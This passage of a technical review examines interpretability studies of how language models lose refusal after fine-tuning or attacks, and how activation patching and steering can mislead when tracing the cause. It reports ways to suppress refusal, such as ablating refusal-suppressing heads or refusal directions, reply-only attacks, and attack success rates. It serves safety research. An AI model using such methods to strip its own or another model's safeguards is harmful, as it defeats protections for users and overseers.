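| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The last column averages ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads per layer as the chosen set. The chosen heads did better than all ten, and the replies did not become less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but none of these prompts was used to select the heads.

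These heads contribute to the misalignment. They necessarily come before the layer where steering was applied, because Haseeb and Tahir searched only the heads before layer 23. Haseeb and Tahir warn that although the direction is easy to follow at the tracing layer, misalignment may first arise elsewhere. They also warn that patching a head doesn't show which weights are responsible.

The five heads together produced about a fifth of the shift at layer 23 in the medical model and about half in the other two. The rest must come from other heads, MLPs or combined effects, and the search did not cover MLPs. The heads' smaller share in the medical model may be one reason the repair was weakest there.

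The three shared heads seem to carry a similar signal whatever the training data. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the heads' outputs between fine-tuned models, the swapped outputs recovered 59 to 119% of the effect that the model's own outputs had on its preference for misaligned replies. However, all three models started from the same weights, and the replies in this test all came from the medical model. Models with different starting weights might use other heads.

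### Refusal that drops just before the reply

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can disappear between the reasoning and the reply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal with a linear classifier trained on last-layer activations to predict whether a model will refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off near that of well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

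The high plateau may partly reflect the request's harmful topic rather than a coming refusal, because the classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The drop would then mark the point where the activations stop representing the topic and start representing the coming reply.

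Yin and colleagues used direct attribution to find the source of the drop. They took what each head wrote to the residual stream at the closing tokens and passed it through the classifier on its own. Most heads had little effect, but a small group in the deeper layers pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating the 3% of heads that most strongly suppressed refusal brought attack success below 10%. For comparison, the intact 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillations in the study had attack success rates of 31.2% and 32.0% on one standard test. In a Llama model with 1,024 heads, 3% would be about 31 heads.

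The ablation is better evidence than the attribution because it changed what the models wrote. However, damaged text can also lower the attack success rate, and Yin and colleagues kept the ablations small in the generation tests because removing many heads could make the output collapse. When they ablated up to 10% of the heads, they measured only the classifier's score, which more than doubled. They did not examine MLPs, and they had no clean run of the same model to patch from.

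When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. The suppressing heads therefore probably respond to something in the reasoning text, which would place the cause upstream at earlier tokens, even though the heads themselves sit late in the network. These heads could also counteract a steering vector added at a middle layer, because they come after it. This is a prediction, since Yin and colleagues did not test steering.

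### How safety training changes the components

If different training produces refusal through different components, searching one model reveals little about where another would lose it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three kinds of safety training on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe replies, training that added written reasoning before each reply, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its patching experiments compare harmful with harmless prompts, so the results concern what produces refusal rather than what removes it.

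In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised training was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33, where 1 is the whole difference between the prompts). After training with added reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which favoured refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, the effect came mainly from MLPs after all three kinds of training. In Gemma, heads and MLPs had similar effects (between 0.24 and 0.47) after supervised training and ORPO, but MLPs again mattered more after training with reasoning.

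So even with the same starting model, the component that causes a weak refusal could be a head or an MLP. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO used a different selection of training prompts. The researchers also measured individual components only in the five layers where patching the whole state had the largest effect. Those layers were late in all three models, so the measurements could not have detected an early MLP that starts the process.

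They then steered towards refusal at two sets of five layers. One set was the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the length of the activations, and the other was the layers where patching had the largest effect. The table shows the change in attack success, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Layers with the largest direction | Layers with the largest patching effect |
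|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | −8.0 | −4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised with reasoning | −18.8 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | −28.2 | −10.8 |

In the Gemma models, the layers with the largest direction came before those with the largest patching effect (layers 27–31 against 37–41 after ordinary supervised training). Steering therefore worked better upstream of the layers that patching had ranked highest. This result is only suggestive, because the same steering strength makes a smaller relative change in later layers, where the residual stream has a larger norm, and a vector added earlier passes through more of the network. In Qwen, steering at the earlier layers also severely reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions, so part of the 28.2 points may come from replies too damaged to be harmful.

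Steering the single head with the largest patching effect worked badly. In the supervised Gemma model, it hardly reduced attack success. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* attributes this to the many other components with similar effects, which compensated. In Llama, steering the suppressing head in layer 30 made the model repeat single tokens or the question. A large patching effect is therefore a poor guide to which head to steer.

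### The case for the last layer

Guo and colleagues locate the fault at the end of the network, partly because patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin after harmless fine-tuning. If they are right, a model that no longer refuses could still have a normal-looking projection at a middle layer, and there would be no upstream sign flip to repair.

That figure does very little to show where the damage began, because patching the final layer restores nearly all of the lost behaviour in any case. Full fine-tuning also changed the few weights after the patch, which presumably accounts for the missing 3.1%.

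Restoration increased with depth and was greatest at the final layer. If the final layer's weights were the whole cause, inserting a clean state just before that layer would restore almost nothing, and restoration would jump at the final layer. The increase with depth is consistent with earlier layers contributing, although it could also occur because information reaches the decision position gradually. Even the increase at the final layer can't be attributed entirely to that layer's weights, because its attention heads also attend to other positions, where the activations still come from the fine-tuned model.

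The second analysis uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state after each layer. This shows how the model would score each word if the later layers did nothing. In the safe model, the scores of refusal words rose through the late layers and ended above those of compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal scores never overtook them.

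This supports the claim that fine-tuning leaves a refusal signal in place. It is also evidence that the problem doesn't originate in the last layer, because the compliance words were already rising earlier than they should. The logit lens can mislead in early layers because later layers still have to transform their states, but this is less of a concern for the late layers examined here.

The third analysis concerns the weights. For each block of weights, Guo and colleagues computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal on each harmful prompt, and from these the empirical Fisher matrix

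F = average of g gᵀ

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how refusal responds to small changes in a given set of weights. It measures how strong that response is in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output weights. On science questions, sharpness in those same output weights rose only 1.2-fold.

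Sharpness shows where refusal is sensitive, which may not be where the damaging change happened. The loss of refusal could also have caused part of the rise in sharpness. For a one-word refusal with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that word's logit is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.5 and its square grows 2,500-fold, whichever weights caused the fall. Science accuracy dropped much less than refusal did, so its sharpness should rise less. But this effect doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the rise in the last layers may still reflect something particular to them.

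Guo and colleagues also found that the behaviour was easy to bring back. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples returned attack success to 0%. In one Llama model, starting the reply with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Both results suggest that the model could still recognise what to refuse, but they don't show where the fault is, because the new training could alter any layer and the apology changes the input to all of them.

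The three analyses are reasonable evidence that compliance overtakes refusal late in the network, but they don't establish whether the problem starts in the last layer. Copying only the original last-layer weights into the fine-tuned model would test that directly.

### Heads or MLPs, early or late, one or many

The answers depend heavily on what each search could find.

| Study | What the search covered | Where the effect appeared | Was the cause before the steering layer? |
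|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Whole state, layer by layer | Layer 20 of 32 or earlier | At that layer or before it |
| August 2026 experiment | Heads and MLP slices | 17 heads in layers 12–19 of 28 | Partly; the direction came from layer 15 |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Heads before layer 23 | Five heads per model, layers 17–22 of 36 | Yes, but the search allowed nothing else |
| Yin and colleagues | Heads at the closing tokens | A few per cent of heads, in deeper layers | No steering test |
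| *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Heads and MLPs in five late layers | Heads or MLPs, depending on the model and training | Does not apply; no behaviour was lost |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole state at one position; sharpness of weights | Last layers | Not established |

Two of the three studies that attribute the loss to attention heads examined only heads. The August 2026 experiment also tested MLPs and still selected only heads, although according to its own report the training had changed an MLP. *Weight Patching* found a similar pattern for instruction following, in which neurons supplied a signal that heads then collected and passed on. Heads may be the best place to intervene on a lost safety behaviour more often than they are its source.

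The split between middle and late layers may come from the measurements as much as from the models. The studies of emergent misalignment judged whole replies and found causes around the middle of the network, while Guo and colleagues scored the first word at the decision position, where information arrives late. The emergent-misalignment studies also trained small adapters, whereas Guo and colleagues trained all the weights. When Guo and colleagues used an adapter instead, attack success after 100 examples fell from 59.6% to 11.0%, so the two kinds of training may well affect different parts of the model.

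The studies agree more on the number of components. Nobody restored a lost behaviour by correcting a single head or MLP. The repairs by patching or ablation changed 5 heads, 17 heads, 3% of all heads or a layer's whole state, and the penalty on features had to cover about 13 features.

None of the studies shows a safety projection changing sign. Haseeb and Tahir came closest, with average cosine shifts of 0.07 to 0.09 towards misalignment at layer 23, but they do not report the cosine values before and after the shift.

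## When does activation patching point to the wrong place?

A patch can restore refusal without correcting whatever removed it. It may interrupt a compliant answer, or act through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Patching can also miss an important component, because other components compensate for the change and the patch has no visible effect.

### Restoring refusal by disruption

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied small open models under an attack that acts only on the reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack cut refusal of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then replaced the residual stream at the start of the reply with the average state from the end of harmful prompts, and refusal returned to 100%. This looks like successful denoising, in which restoring information about harm restores refusal.

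However, the average state from harmless prompts also restored refusal to 100%, at every layer. That state carries no information about a harmful request, so the patch can't have worked by restoring that information. Kwon concludes that inserting any state from the end of a prompt interrupts the compliant text, and the model then defaults to refusing. The harmful request is still in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it.

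An experiment on attention supports this explanation. Kwon stopped the early reply tokens from attending to the tokens that the attack had introduced. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% after removing an equal amount of attention to other tokens. The same step cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to restore. The matched control left harmful content at 64%. If a safety-trained model refuses when something interrupts compliance, many kinds of damage will increase refusal and so look like a repair.

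In a stricter test of a narrower intervention, Kwon took the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and added it at layer 12, only at the reply positions. This restored 48% of refusals, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. But the random directions ranged from 0 to 60%, so at least one did better than the harm direction. If Kwon had used only one random direction as the control, the harm direction could have seemed either better or worse than random. On held-out prompts, the harm direction restored 42% of refusals and random directions restored 13%.

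The result also depended on where Kwon added the direction. The table gives refusal rates in percent under the attack. Both rows use the same direction, layer and strength.

| Positions | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 48 | 12 |
| Prompt and reply | 58 | 40 |

Adding the direction to the prompt makes later layers process a harmless request as if it were harmful, which explains the extra over-refusal. Adding it to the first half of the reply restored about as much refusal as adding it to the whole reply (42% and 41%), while adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it to the whole reply at half strength restored no refusal. A comparison of sites therefore has to keep the strength at each position constant, because otherwise a difference caused by strength may be attributed to location.

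Kwon's most successful intervention took the model's average state over the first half of the reply in runs where it refused, and subtracted the corresponding average from attacked runs. Adding this difference restored refusal on 74% of held-out prompts, while a random vector of equal length restored it on none. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction, but a random vector is a weaker control than the harmless-prompt state. Adding the difference also removes whatever the compliant text had added to the activations, so part of the effect could come from interrupting the compliant reply. Computing the same difference on harmless prompts, with and without the attack, would test this.

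A negative projection onto the harm direction at the start of the reply is poor evidence that an upstream component now assesses the request differently, because the projection depends heavily on which token occupies that position. In Kwon's study, the projection there averaged 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but fell to −0.82 when Kwon put unrelated, harmless text in the same place.

### Directions that open a dormant path

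Patching along one direction changes less of the activation than a full patch does, but it can create a signal that neither run contained. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that has three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ varies with the input x but has no effect on the output. h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is constant. Only h₃ both varies with x and affects the output. Suppose that x is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the changed run, and that a positive output means refusal.

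| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Changed run | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Changed run, h₃ patched | −3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Changed run, h₁ and h₂ both patched | 4 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Changed run, patched along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 4 |

The last patch uses the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 7 in h₁, so their projections onto this vector differ by 7/√2, and moving the activation that far along it adds 3.5 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₂ raises the output to 4, although h₃ still has its changed value. A researcher who tried only this patch would conclude that this direction carries the refusal signal. Copying the clean values of both h₁ and h₂ shows that the conclusion is wrong, because the output doesn't change.

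Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the right name. They trained a direction inside the layer 8 MLP so that patching along it would change which name got the higher logit. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, whereas patching the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly increased the difference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the corresponding test for a direction trained in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

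MLPs are especially prone to this problem. In an MLP with 3,072 hidden values and 768 outputs, at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Directions trained to change the output are also at risk, since training selects for any direction that has that effect. A difference-in-means vector computed from the clean and changed runs is safer because the averages of the two runs don't differ along a dormant direction, so the vector has no component along it. That protection is lost if the vector comes from other data, such as a refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts and then used to patch between an original and a fine-tuned model.

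In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues disputed Makelov and colleagues' argument. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so relying on those dimensions doesn't make a direction false. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that they questioned how common the problem is in practice.

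The small network partly supports this reply. Its activation projects onto the diagonal with value x/√2, and its output weights project with value √2, so the diagonal contributes exactly x to the output. With different axes, the diagonal would count as the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but argue that, in a real model, the same change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it.

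The dispute has limited bearing on tracing a lost refusal. If patching a whole MLP does not change the model's refusals, the MLP's net contribution to the loss of refusal on those prompts is close to zero, at least when it is patched alone. This holds even if a direction inside the MLP can be used to restore refusal.

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the error, which they call a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In Pythia-1b, they trained a patch that used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. Verb number doesn't depend on gender in English or in the unpatched model. The patch created that dependence by linking a direction for gender to one for verb number.

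Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible-looking case in two-digit addition. A trained patch in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to locate the carried one, because it changed the tens digit as expected. To test whether such features were genuine, they moved activations across the two-dimensional plane that each patch used and recorded the output at each point. For a genuine verb-number feature, each group of prompts lay in the region that produced its own output, whereas for the parasite features both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same.

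For addition, they also ablated the two dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they ablated random pairs of dimensions. Patching the two dimensions could control the answer, but the model could add almost as accurately without them. The ablation isn't conclusive by itself, because later components might have compensated for it.

A search for the cause of lost refusal could go wrong in the same way. Researchers might train a direction so that patching along it, from an original model into one fine-tuned on medical text, restores refusal. That direction might combine a direction for medical style with an unrelated one that triggers refusals. Patching along it could then restore refusal on new prompts without helping the researchers find out why refusal was lost.

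### Checking whether a patched state is realistic

Even a patch from a well-matched clean run combines a clean activation with changed activations elsewhere, a combination the model may never produce by itself. Grant and colleagues found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside the model's natural distribution (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

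*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this. It calculates how far a patched activation a is from the average μ of normal activations, adjusting for how much they vary in each direction:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. By default, the library flags an activation when D is above 2. It classes a flagged patch as a likely error if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs.

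The fixed threshold is questionable because D grows with the number of dimensions. An ordinary activation with 128 independent, normally distributed coordinates would have a D of about 11. Comparing the patched activation with unpatched ones from new prompts would avoid this problem. The 10% rule can't reliably identify errors either, since a genuine repair should also have a large effect. The check can also miss parasite features, because they may move an activation to a value that is normal for other inputs.

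### Why one component's null result is weak evidence

Suppose a model refuses when the total written along the safety direction exceeds 1. Component A writes 4, and component B writes nothing while A is active. If researchers ablate A, B becomes active and writes 3, so the model still refuses. Ablating B alone changes nothing. Only ablating both makes the model comply. Either component is enough to cause refusal (an OR arrangement with B as the backup), so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

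In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such compensation in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to search Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose joint ablation makes the models answer harmful prompts, and selected 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. But 1,656 of those in Gemma and 77 of those in Llama were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to matter.

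When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which Llama complied fell from about 600 of 861 to 372, and in Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103. Ablating a feature that stays inactive should do nothing, so ablating the other features must have activated these, and they then helped to produce refusals. This shows that compensation occurs, but not whether these features are backups in normal use, because the ablation could have created unusual activations that triggered them.

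In July 2026, a researcher reported from an informal experiment that refusal is spread redundantly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researcher computed a refusal direction for each layer and ablated it at that layer. The attack succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful prompts, and on 98% when the researcher skipped layer 12, which had the strongest effect in a separate sweep of single layers.

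This shows that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary if one also intervenes at every other layer, but it is weaker evidence that other layers produce refusal independently. What layer 12 adds to the residual stream stays there, so ablation at layer 13 can remove most of it if the two layers have similar directions. A better test would remove only what each layer adds.

Kwon separately ablated each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and none of the ablations reduced refusal. They did change the model's next-token logits, so the code had an effect. But the experiment recorded refusal rates, which can stay the same despite a large drop in the margin, and it didn't test individual MLP neurons.

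Null results are just as ambiguous in denoising. The component may be one of two that must both be restored (an AND arrangement), or a later component may cancel the restored signal. Running the same test on a component already known to matter helps check the method. If the test misses that component too, its other null results are weak evidence that the components tested don't matter.

### Finding where something happens without being able to change it there

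In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact with where editing the weights can change it. According to the summary in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), the location did not predict where editing would succeed. Makelov and colleagues suggest that editing can succeed in an MLP that never stored the fact by activating a dormant path there. A small edit to the MLP's weights can do this because it can have nearly the same effect as a patch along one direction.

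Agarwal and colleagues tested the same assumption for steering. They studied long calculations that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. The tasks were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, and the five models had 14 to 72 billion parameters. For each error, they replayed the model's text up to the wrong sign and used the logit lens to measure how much higher the wrong sign scored than the right one at each layer. This gap peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of the errors they could locate, depending on the model and task.

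They then subtracted a direction for the minus sign at selected late layers. At the highest dose, this changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in held-out cases. A random direction of equal size changed only 1 of 923 in the whole experiment. Phi-4 had the most consistently late errors (97% on determinants and 100% on integration), but steering changed only about 4% of them.

Phi-4's result is less paradoxical than this suggests, because a late peak only loosely defines where an error is located. At least 15 late layers in Phi-4 contributed to the sign, so its errors were well localised in depth but not in any small set of components. Phi-4 also strongly preferred the wrong sign, by a median of 17.8 logits, and ablating the 15 layers that contributed most reduced this lead by only 1.34. Four of the five models also showed a late peak on simple subtractions that they nearly always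 got right, so the peak isn't specific to errors.

Even where steering worked, it didn't correct the cause of the errors. On determinants in Llama-3.3-70B, the same intervention removed minus signs whether or not they were right. It changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs to plus signs, but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. In a separate patching test, copying average states from correct solutions into wrong ones repaired almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the layers which always favour a minus sign do so in both kinds of solution, so the states at those layers in correct solutions contain nothing that would fix the error.

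### Damage close to the repaired prompts

Testing a repair only on the prompts that exposed the failure would miss this kind of side effect. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave a usable answer to a harmful request. The paper uses "activation patching" to mean steering as a repair, not the search for causes. Each case has 29 related prompts, written with the help of a language model. Nineteen rephrase the harmful request, five keep its structure but ask for something harmless, and five use its harmful words in a harmless question.

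The table shows how four steering methods performed on Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless related prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
| AST (same steering on every prompt) | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |
| CAST (steers only on certain activation patterns) | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |
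| AdaSteer (strength depends on a harmfulness signal) | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.47 |
| AlphaSteer (trained to limit side effects) | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.78 |

With CAST, the MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, but the share of related harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. A general test such as MMLU can therefore miss a large side effect near the repaired behaviour. The side effect also depends on the type of harmless prompt. With AlphaSteer, Llama refused few harmless prompts just because they contained harmful words, but many because they had the same structure as a harmful request.

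Canesse and colleagues did not test patches used to trace a cause, or models that had lost refusal through fine-tuning, but their related prompts would still be useful in either case. If a patch restores refusal on harmful prompts but also triggers it on harmless ones with similar wording, it has probably not recovered the original distinction between them.

### The minimum controls for an upstream cause

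*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and patches from unrelated states. The experiments above suggest seven controls for a claim that a particular component caused a loss of refusal. Successful steering at the component isn't one of them, because steering can succeed at a component that didn't cause the loss and fail at the one that did.

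1. Copy in a state from a harmless prompt at the same site. It should restore much less refusal than the clean state does. Lee and colleagues ran a similar control in the noising direction, using a model fine-tuned on harmless data.
2. Compare the patch with many random directions of equal length, or with many random sets of components from the same layers. Report the range of their effects as well as the average.
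3. If the claim concerns one direction inside a component, patch the whole component too. If only the direction works, it may have opened a dormant path.
4. Compare the patched activation with normal activations at that site. If it is unusual, repeat the test with more closely matched runs.
5. Copy the changed values into the clean run, for the whole suspected set at once. Refusal should fall. If it doesn't, look for components that compensated before dropping the claim.
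6. Restore the component's inputs without patching the component itself. If its output recovers, at least part of the cause is further upstream.
7. Fix the sites and strengths, then generate full replies to new harmful prompts and to harmless prompts that share their words or structure.
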